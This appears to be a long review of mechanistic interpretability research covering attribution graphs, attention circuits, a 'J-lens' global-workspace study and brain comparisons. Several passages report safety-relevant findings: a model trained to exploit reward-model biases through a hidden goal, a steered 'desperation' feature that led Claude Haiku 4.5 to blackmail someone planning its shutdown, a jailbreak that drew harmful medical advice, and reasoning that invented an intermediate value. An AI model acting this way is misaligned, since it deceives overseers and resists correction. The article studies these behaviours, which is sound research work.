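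The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so researchers test it by intervening on that model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for an unfinished sentence that Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete by naming the capital of the state Dallas is in. The model correctly answered "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on those that promote naming a capital. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features changed the answer to "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", a shortcut that operated alongside the two-step reasoning.

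Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes and believe that even those cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The tests of these graphs are also coarse, since researchers usually changed several features at once and used the range of layers where the change had most effect. In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the original model and the replacement model with its error nodes. The effects in the two models were similar one layer later but diverged over the layers after that.

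Error nodes account for some of the failures. When a prompt asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words. Inactive features cause other failures. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. A researcher has to know why these features were off to explain why the model invents an answer, but a graph normally includes only active features.

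### Explaining attention and removing the errors

Freezing attention left the largest gap. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An attribution graph traced this completion to the earlier "Sally", but because attention was frozen, the graph could not show why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap in July 2025. An attention head scores a pair of positions by calculating

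score = qᵀWk

The query vector q comes from the position that is receiving information, the key vector k comes from the position that may supply it, and W is a fixed matrix. An SAE can split each vector into features. If q = q₁ + q₂ and k = k₁ + k₂, then

score = q₁ᵀWk₁ + q₁ᵀWk₂ + q₂ᵀWk₁ + q₂ᵀWk₂

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph.

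In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads matched features for the names of aunts and uncles at the two positions. When the researchers suppressed these features on the key side, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers also studied how the model checks whether a banana is yellow. They found that some heads respond when the fruit and the colour match and others when they don't, whereas they had expected the model to work out the colour first and then compare. They could change the model's "Yes" to "No" by steering what these heads received.

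Circuits still leave some of the computation hidden. Kamath and colleagues showed that when a model is asked when the Second World War ended, attention heads attend to the option with active "correct answer" features, but error nodes obscured part of how the model identifies 1945 as correct. The score for one position also doesn't fully explain attention, because positions compete and researchers still have to work out by hand why the others received less attention.

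Circuits built from neurons avoid reconstruction errors. Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas study in Llama 3.1 8B and found 257 influential neurons. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions, and the 23 fell into the same six groups Anthropic had found in Haiku. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. This agreement between two models and two kinds of unit strengthens the case for two-step reasoning. But the neuron method also freezes attention, and a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

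### Harm pressure in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer a question correctly but get it wrong when the user adds that they plan to use the answer to cause harm. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, call this harm pressure. In a preliminary study, they paired 129 two-option questions with statements of harmful intent. The model answered every question correctly without the statements but only 62 (48.1%) with them, about what guessing would achieve.

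Goel and colleagues considered three explanations, and the evidence favoured the one in which refusal features interfere with the heads that normally select the answer. These heads often attended to the wrong option, which counts against the second explanation, that the model selects the correct option and a later layer reverses the choice. The third explanation was that the statement changes which answer the model represents as true, but the "correct answer" features, though weaker than before, were still stronger on the correct option in 93% of cases.

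In ordinary text, one feature is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative, so the researchers named it "refuse and redirect". On the query side of the answer-selecting heads, it reduces attention to positions where "harm detection" features are active. Its interaction with the "harm detection" features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. It had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features.

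Some made-up scores show how this could produce a wrong answer:

| Pair of features | Correct option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer needed" and "correct answer" | 5 | 2 |
| "Refuse and redirect" and "harm detection" | −4 | −0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 1.5 |

The head attends slightly more to the wrong option, even though the signal for the correct one is still present. Without the "refuse and redirect" feature, the totals would be 5 and 2, and the head would attend more to the correct option.

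When Goel and colleagues steered the model against this feature, accuracy rose to 93%. Steering only the query side of some middle-layer heads had the same effect. The query-side result is the best evidence for the proposed route because the steering directly changed only where those heads attended.

In the made-up example, removing the harm signal from the correct option should also restore the right answer, but in Haiku it did not do so consistently. Adding the harm signal to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest that many features across several layers may contribute to harm detection. They also found that error terms interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways they have not yet characterised.

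The study therefore explains much of how Haiku selects the wrong option once the refusal feature is active, but less of how a statement of harmful intent produces the signals that the heads respond to. It also doesn't show that the model has a strategy of withholding answers. Accuracy near chance looks more like disrupted selection than a policy of consistently answering wrongly, although a policy of sometimes answering wrongly could produce the same accuracy.

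### From one prompt to all prompts

The harm-pressure result covers 129 questions in one format. Goel and colleagues found similar interactions when users listed medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice, but did not test those cases as thoroughly. A general explanation of refusal would need to specify when the same circuit operates and what replaces it when it does not.

In principle, researchers could read this from connections that stay the same on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues did this for two-digit addition, where features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both connect to a feature for numbers ending in 5. Outside such narrow areas, they found the connections hard to interpret. Many strong connections join features that are never active together, so they have no effect on what the model does.

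A single circuit found for a whole set of prompts can combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. The circuit for the mixed set had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, so a researcher could easily have taken it for a single mechanism. But the circuit for addition alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on boxes, and the mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the circuits for the two tasks.

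They then varied the wording, complexity or subject of prompts within four tasks and tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. The circuits transferred in one direction in 86 pairs and in neither direction in seven. In one model, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

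Nobody seems to have measured what share of a model's behaviour the known circuits cover. In the closest attempt, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models. They asked whether a task's circuit is consistent, meaning the same parts recur across prompts, and whether it is specific to that task.

Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers were consistent across prompts for the same task. Parts that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of 88.6% of the circuit for a single prompt. But these circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of neurons were specific but inconsistent, with recurring neurons making up only 3.9% of a single prompt's circuit. For the circuits made of heads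 and layers, a second way of estimating each part's importance gave a gap of 5.4 points instead of 0.7, and it often selected different parts. A separate difficulty is whether a task has a unique circuit at all.

These results don't rule out broader mechanisms, because circuits with few neurons in common can still use related representations. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) examined how a Qwen model handles tasks with an ordered cycle, such as weekdays, months and musical notes. The median overlap between two tasks' circuits was about 12% of their combined neurons, yet activity from one task could partly repair a damaged circuit for another. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), 73% of the attention heads identified for a task were the same whether the prompt gave examples or instructions. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*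 (2026) found that the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John carries over to some variants of the prompt, but with extra connections.

Circuit overlap can also help predict behaviour. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses a reference circuit to predict whether a model's arithmetic carries over between digits and words, including on individual problems. This goes further than describing a correct answer afterwards, but it covers only one skill.

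Other researchers are trying to combine graphs from many prompts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines graphs for several phrasings of the same fact and discards features that change in inconsistent directions. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automatically groups neurons by which input words activate them and which outputs they promote across a set of prompts. It recovered interpretable groups for the state-capitals task and found groups responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) that made Llama 3.1 8B give harmful medical advice.

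Automation lets researchers examine more prompts. A researcher can spend one or two hours labelling a graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do this, which cost a few cents for a small graph. On 100 two-step questions like the one about Dallas, it found the intermediate state or country 97 times. They then labelled 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, selected ten for human review and found two interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the prompt had not mentioned water. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known mechanism. Researchers can now search many graphs this way, but the labelled graphs do not yet explain how their mechanisms fit together.

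### From one behaviour to a disposition

A disposition is a tendency that appears in many situations, such as a tendency to deceive or to pursue a hidden goal. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One such bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model also exploited other biases that it had learned about but had not been directly trained on.

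Features for these biases were active in every conversation between a human and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant. Suppressing these features reduced the probability that the model would add a rhyme about its own poem from about 48% to 12%. It also made the model less likely to suggest calling the emergency services after a question about law schools, from 42% of responses to 6%. These results connect several odd behaviours to one set of features, and a circuit for only one of those behaviours could not show that connection.

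Even so, the features were only part of the disposition, because the model also had stronger pathways that bypassed them and promoted chocolate in recipes. The researchers knew about the hidden goal, which made it easier to recognise the relevant features. Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find a dangerous mechanism in an ordinary model would be only weak evidence that none exists.

Features with similar labels can also have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, tested several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5. In their scenario, an assistant learns that someone plans to shut it down and finds compromising information about that person. The model normally recognises the test and refuses to use the information. Of the features the researchers steered, only one made the model resort to blackmail. Judging by their downstream connections,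 that feature seemed to relate to acting on desperation and the others only to discussing it.

They then tested whether such connections help predict which feature will have an effect. A language model ranked the candidates in ten groups of three to five similar features, with 0 as a perfect score and 0.5 as chance. The correct feature's average score was 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 with its later connections added. This is a modest gain on a small test, and most of the work of linking features to dispositions remains.

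### From one forward pass to a long task

An attribution graph explains part of one forward pass, which is a single run through a model's layers that produces the scores for the next token. But an agent on a long task may produce many thousands of tokens, use tools and read the results. Each output can change what the model receives next, much as a fly's movements change what it senses.

Some circuits do extend beyond the next token. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model Haiku activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the next line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. But this plan covered only one line, and they could inspect where it formed. To explain why an agent abandons a goal after several hours,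 researchers would need to follow the goal through many forward passes and changes of context.

Researchers could use the model's written reasoning to link those passes, but it can mislead. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku had worked backwards from a target answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. Another approach is to describe longer stretches of activity. Der, Kamath and Thompson (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) have begun work on "turn-averaged" SAEs, whose unit is a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token. These SAEs could make a long exchange easier to follow, but researchers would still have to explain how one turn affects the next.

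### From a trained model to why training produced it

Developers train a base model to predict text, then train it further to act as an assistant. Haiku's base model answers all 129 harm-pressure questions correctly even with the harmful statements, so the behaviour appeared only after the later training. Goel and colleagues do not know whether that training created the mechanism or extended one already in the base model, or which training examples were responsible.

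The developers had directly trained the model with the hidden goal to add chocolate to recipes, and that behaviour had its own pathways. They had not directly trained the rhymes or the advice to call the emergency services, and these depended more on the general features for reward-model biases. Direct training plausibly built the separate pathways, but the researchers inferred this from the finished model. To test it, they would have to change the training and see whether the circuit changed as expected.

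Li and Subramani extracted circuits from saved copies of OLMo-2-1B, an open model, throughout its initial training. The circuits' consistency from prompt to prompt peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. They also tried to measure whether the circuits were necessary for the tasks, but the results were hard to interpret because the model performed at about chance for most of its training.

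## Do language models have a shared workspace between circuits and behaviour?

Most circuits that researchers have traced cover a single task or prompt. If such circuits pass results to one another in a common format, researchers could learn much of what a model is working on by reading that format, without first tracing every circuit. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of such a format in their July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their claim is the most developed mesoscale claim about a language model so far, and it takes its main idea from a theory of consciousness.

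### A theory about access to information

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly without our awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors, and a person can then report it, hold it in mind and reason with it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped turn this idea into a theory of brain circuits, summarise it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of three responses that Anthropic invited. In their version, information enters the workspace through "ignition". About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, activity either jumps to a strong, widespread state or dies away.

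The theory explains access to information, which philosophers distinguish from subjective experience, or what it feels like to see red or be in pain. Some supporters of the theory, including Dehaene and Naccache, think explaining access will leave nothing about experience to explain, while others disagree. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models experience anything, and their experiments test only access.

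### The J-lens

People can usually put the contents of the workspace into words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's last matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. It works well near the end of the model but poorly at earlier layers, because the layers it skips change how the model represents things.

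The J-lens corrects for those layers. The J stands for Jacobian, a table that shows how much each number in one vector changes when someone slightly changes each number in another. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J_ℓ = average of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t)

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. To read an activation h, they apply the model's usual output steps to J_ℓh:

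readout = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓh))

The norm step rescales the vector, the model's last matrix, W_U, converts it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top few tokens are the words that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to say.

The averaging is important because an activation can have one effect in most contexts and a different effect in a particular one. Suppose researchers strengthen one direction slightly in three prompts and measure how much the scores for two words rise. The numbers here are made up:

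| Subject of the prompt | Effect on "spider" | Effect on "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | 1 | 3 |
| Webs | 2 | 0 |
| Phobias | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

The average ranks "spider" first, because the link to "eight" depends on the question. The first prompt alone would suggest that the direction stood for "eight". Another method, the tuned lens, uses a matrix trained to predict the model's final output from an earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer and miss the steps before it.

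### From the lens to the J-space

The J-lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own vector at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so combining these vectors without limit could describe almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations made by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, in non-negative amounts. In the earlier example with directions for French, cooking and code in a plane, a limit of one vector would give three rays from the origin. The J-space is therefore a large collection of narrow regions rather than a single surface like a neural manifold.

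They chose 25 because adding more vectors beyond that typically described an activation no better than adding random ones. At that limit, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Most of the variation comes from something else, such as grammar and bookkeeping about the text. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, warns against reading the figure as 10% of the model's dimensions or of its information.

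The readouts made sense only in a band of layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments. Readouts from earlier layers were mostly noise, and those from later layers mainly showed the next token.

### Reports and unspoken steps

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was near the top of the readout. This could have been only a record of a choice made elsewhere in the model. The paper compares such a record to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To test this possibility, the researchers measured how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors the activations contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest unchanged. The model then answered "Rugby".

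To test whether a different representation of rugby would have worked just as well, the researchers built a vector for each concept without using the J-lens, from the model's activations after prompts such as "Tell me about rugby". They split each vector into its J-space part, which had only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder, then scaled both to the same size. Swapping the J-space part moved the new item into the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for pure J-lens vectors.

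The J-lens selects vectors by their effect on the model's output, so some link between those vectors and the model's reports is built into the method. Intermediate steps that never appear in the output are a better test. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, and when the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unstated step produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

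They repeated the split on 90 such questions, again using vectors they had built without the J-lens:

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item in top five | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of a concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the relevant J-space contents held fixed | 0% | 6% |

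The last row suggests that even the small effect of the rest came mostly from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

Swaps of an unspoken step, such as "spider", took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swaps of an answer, such as "eight". If the "spider" vector changed the answer directly because it also contained a little of "eight", both swaps should work at the same depth. The model therefore seems to use the step to find the answer. In a sum with two unspoken steps, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

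The model could also bring a concept into the J-space on request. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence correctly, and "orange" was the top word in the readout at several layers. A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned at all.

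If the J-space is a common format, the same vector should work for many purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Across a wider range of subjects, however, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors for number words don't closely match how it represents them.

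### Tasks that bypass the J-space

A workspace should matter for some tasks but not others. The researchers gave the model short Spanish passages that never mentioned the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and could still detect an inserted French sentence.

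"Spanish" appeared about equally often in the readouts for all these tasks, so an intervention was needed, as with neurons A and B, to show where the model used the information.

In other cases the information entered the J-space only when a task called for it. Sonnet 4.5 tracks the length of a line of text so that it can break the next line in the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout while it did this. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke lines.

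The researchers then removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The model still wrote fluently, and its scores barely changed on answering multiple-choice questions, judging a text's sentiment and finding answers in a passage. On two-step questions, the heaviest ablation cut accuracy to near zero. The quality of translations, summaries and sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. The ablation did much less damage to maths performance when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

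Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive the ablation "automatic" and the others flexible. The distinction fits line breaks and Spanish prose, but it is less clear for trivia, where the ablation hurt open questions but not multiple-choice ones. They admit that they cannot predict which tasks need the J-space. They also suggest that "automatic", in a model, could mean surviving without the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, and no experiment could refute it.

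### Whether it deserves the name

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark. They accept that the contents of the J-space are reportable, limited in number and available for many uses, and they find it striking that training produced this arrangement without anyone designing it. They also list differences from the brain. In their theory, the workspace depends on particular neurons with long-range connections, whereas the J-space is a set of directions in the same units the model uses for everything else.

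A larger difference is that recurrent loops between regions keep the brain's workspace active, while a transformer's forward pass has no loops. Dehaene and Naccache allow that a stack of layers might do part of the job of a loop, as might feeding the model's output tokens back in as input. Some experimental models run the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the J-lens to these models. In an example from one of them, Ouro-2.6B, the lens picked up several candidate sports partway through the loops, before the model settled on rugby.

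Dehaene and Naccache's first draft also pointed out that nobody had shown ignition in the model. Gurnee and colleagues then tested for it by putting a blend of two countries into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and gradually changing the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed roughly in step with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This looks like ignition, but the switch was visible in the activation as a whole and only somewhat sharper in the J-space. The experiment also doesn't show one concept shutting out an unrelated one, which the theory predicts for a workspace of limited capacity.

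The evidence on capacity is mixed. Twenty-five active vectors would be far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory, but many of the vectors are variations on one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space contained only about six of the words read so far at any point, and any single layer contained only one or two. When the list was of animals, the J-space contained nearly all of them, including ones the model had not yet read. Holding a concept in mind made the model somewhat worse at mental arithmetic.

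The second commentary is by Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. They separate three claims:

- Some representations in the model are available for report and reasoning.
- Those representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
- The stream is a global workspace in the full sense of the theory.

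Butlin and colleagues think the paper strongly supports the first claim. They see promising signs for the second but are not convinced. One is that the MLP layers in the middle of the model amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Another involves the 1% of attention heads that best copy these vectors between positions. In one test, the researchers added the vector for a word such as "lightning" while the model read a question, then asked it what thought someone had injected. Switching off those heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, although it changed the model's next-token prediction at only 5% of positions in ordinary text. Butlin and colleagues reply that a method that looks for vectors with large effects on the output will naturally find influential ones, and that each vector might affect the output by a different route. The figures for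 the heads are also averages, so the heads may carry only fragments of the J-space.

The third claim depends on what "broadcast" means. In the theory, the workspace sends its contents to every specialised module. Gurnee and colleagues did not find clearly separate modules in the model, and a transformer may consist of many overlapping circuits of very different sizes. Butlin and colleagues point out that wide influence over such circuits is different from broadcast to a fixed set of modules, though they do not object to the word "workspace". The second claim matters more than the third for mesoscale explanation, because the J-space is a working part of the model if the accessible representations share mechanisms, and otherwise only a useful list of representations that happen to have similar effects.

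### Attempts to reproduce the results

The third commentary, by Neel Nanda, includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda considers the core claims replicated and is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked well, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed. Nanda thinks these failures could be due to mistakes in the replication or to the model being weaker.

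On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the unspoken step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that the model may represent similarly. Even so, the Qwen results support the J-lens as a way of reading concepts more than they support the claim that the model uses those concepts to reason.

*JLence*, one person's replication on a Mac, used four Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters. It reproduced five of the six findings it tested, but not the selective effects that distinguish a workspace from an ordinary set of concept directions. Swapping Spanish for French changed the model's answer about the passage's language, but also made it continue the passage in French. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, removing J-space directions reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, while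 removing the same number of random directions reduced it by 31.8%. In the same model, swapping France for China also changed the answer for the capital of Germany to Beijing.

*JLence* attributes the failure to the size of the models, but its simpler way of choosing what to remove could also explain it. Nanda's team did not report a test of selectivity, so the evidence that some tasks bypass the J-space comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

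Results on reading also vary with the model. In Gemma 3 4B, *J-Space* found "spiders" at the top of the J-lens readout several layers before the logit lens showed anything similar. But in GPT-2, *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens even on the task that should have favoured it, and fitting it to 150 sequences instead of 30 did not help. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about Claude, but it shows that the method is not reliable in every transformer.

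### Noise, missing concepts and newer lenses

The J-lens has vectors only for concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", meaning instructions hidden in a text to take control of a model, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to notice that they belong together. The J-lens may miss other concepts altogether. Some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise or real contents that nobody has recognised. Nanda expects many false positives and recommends the J-lens more for suggesting hypotheses, for instance in safety audits, than for confirming them.

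A readout also doesn't show how its concepts fit together. A list with "dog", "cat" and "chase" could come from "the dog chases the cat" or "the cat chases the dog". The model may represent who chases whom in a way that the J-lens cannot detect. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) proposes an experiment to test whether the J-space really lacks such structure or only appears to because of a weak method, a quirk of the tool or a quirk of one model.

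Several groups have tried to reduce the noise. *R Lens making J Lens more faithful on early layers* changes the Jacobian calculation so that fewer errors build up on the way back through the layers. The R-lens gives clearer readouts in early layers and finds some concepts that the J-lens misses. The first third of the model may therefore appear empty partly because of flaws in the J-lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the effects in the Jacobian, and proposes leaving out the rest. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), keeping only the strongest 20% of pairs helped the lens find intermediate concepts on five of six tasks in Qwen3-8B.

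The J++ lens, which Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey described in *Circuits Updates* in October 2026, combines some of these ideas. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. It also uses the R-lens calculation and filters out words that appear for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the J-lens. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, but they did not test whether those steps belong to a workspace.

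### Variables and algorithms

Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms. A variable is information the model stores and uses, such as "spider" in the question about legs. An algorithm is the series of operations that produces and uses that variable. The J-lens finds variables, and swaps can show that later layers depend on them. Neither explains how the model gets from "the animal that spins webs" to "spider", or from "spider" to 8. Attribution graphs address that kind of question.

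The J-space is therefore an incomplete mechanistic explanation by the standard set out earlier. It describes some of what the parts of a model pass to one another, and the broadcast heads are early evidence of how they pass it, but most of the operations are missing. Gurnee and colleagues can make a concept enter the J-space by changing the question, but they have not found the mechanism that causes it to enter.

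Nanda's team found one possible exception in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases. Tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the readout when the model processed an ambiguous sentence, such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." The model normally recognised the pun, but it was more likely to miss it when the researchers steered against these tokens, and in one case it listed the health benefits of eggs. Nanda's best guess is that the tokens represent a procedure the model is about to carry out, in which case a variable would reveal something about the algorithm. The evidence is preliminary, because removing the tokens, rather than steering against them, had little effect, and strong steering can disrupt a model in other ways.

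## How far does the comparison between brains and language models hold?

Neuroscientists often blame the gap in their explanations between components and behaviour on what they cannot measure. Researchers who study language models can measure almost everything inside a model, and they have a gap too. How much we can learn about one case from the other depends on how similar they are. Vilas and colleagues say the main difference between the two fields is that artificial networks are accessible while brains are opaque. Some other differences make models harder to learn from.

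| | Brains | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Access to units | Recordings usually sample a small share of the cells | Anyone with the weights can read every activation |
| Repeatability | Firing varies each time an animal meets the same stimulus | The same input gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences |
| Intervention | Stimulation, silencing and lesions, with side effects and strict limits in people | Researchers can change any activation or weight and then undo the change |
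| Wiring | Maps of the worm and the fly, often without signs or strengths | Every connection and its exact strength |
| Learning rule | Unknown | Gradient descent, which nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error |
| Loops | Feedback between cells and between regions | None within a standard forward pass, but output tokens return as input |
| Cells and body | Hundreds of cell types, drifting chemicals, muscles and senses | A few kinds of unit, repeated many times, and no body |
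| History | Evolution and development, partly shared with other animals | Training that developers can record and repeat |
| Individuals | Many, all different | A few leading models, each with any number of identical copies |

### What full access changes

*From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) compares research on memory in brains and in language models. In rodents, researchers can target the groups of cells involved in learning something, but in people and macaques their interventions usually affect broader circuits. The review concludes that language models are ahead only "in experimental access", not in memory itself. This advantage depends on having the models' weights, which the leading companies keep private. Outside researchers therefore mostly study open models, and most of the detailed findings about Claude come from Anthropic.

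Because a model is repeatable, a researcher can run the same prompt twice, change one activation the second time, and attribute any difference in the output to that change. A neuroscientist has to compare averages over many trials, during which the animal may tire or learn. But even a precisely measured effect can be hard to interpret. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Zhimin Hu and colleagues give the example of a brain region in zebra finches. Briefly silencing it disrupts the bird's song at once, but after permanent damage to it the song recovers. Sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect exaggerates the region's own role. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in language models. When researchers remove an attention head, later components partly compensate, and how much they do so varies with the input.

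Another clear advantage of studying language models is that developers know the rule that trained their model, because they wrote it. On the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 219 Xaq Pitkow*), the neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow calls learning the "biggest gaping hole in neuroscience" and says the brain's learning rule is unknown because nobody can measure it yet. But knowing a model's rule has not let developers explain why training produced a particular circuit, such as the one behind harm pressure in Haiku.

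*The big picture*, a page on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, relays an objection that calling artificial networks "model organisms" disregards how much a shared evolutionary past explains across species. Language model researchers lack this advantage because two models have no common ancestor in this sense, though they may share an architecture and much of their training text. Researchers can study identical copies of a model, so they don't have to average over individuals whose circuits differ, as lobsters' circuits do. But a finding about one model may not apply to the next. For example, the J-lens worked well on Claude but poorly on GPT-2.

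### What the remaining gap suggests

Researchers can measure a language model completely, but they still struggle to explain how its components produce its behaviour. The similar gap in neuroscience therefore seems to be partly conceptual, and not only the result of missing measurements. Researchers do not know which groups of components to treat as parts, or which operations to look for. Jonas and Kording used a microprocessor to make much the same argument. Language models are a better comparison in one respect because, like brains, they learned what they do and nobody designed their circuits.

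Recent work in neuroscience supports the same conclusion. Ba writes that a decade of major advances in recording has not produced a mechanistic theory linking computation to intelligent behaviour. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) revisited a 2014 book of predictions and found that atlases and tools had improved, while methods of analysis remained mostly similar.

Bence Ölveczky, a neuroscientist at Harvard, takes the argument further in The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026). Early in his career, he could break a complex computation into a sequence of simple steps by tracing signals from cell to cell in the retina and from region to region in the brain of a singing finch. This approach has not worked for the cortex. Ölveczky suspects that explaining complex behaviour will take new methods and perhaps a new concept of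 "understanding".

Complete access to the internals of language models has not been enough to explain them, but nearly complete measurement may still be necessary to explain an animal's brain. The fly simulations depended on a connectome, and the worm's chemical signals require measurements that a connectome does not supply.

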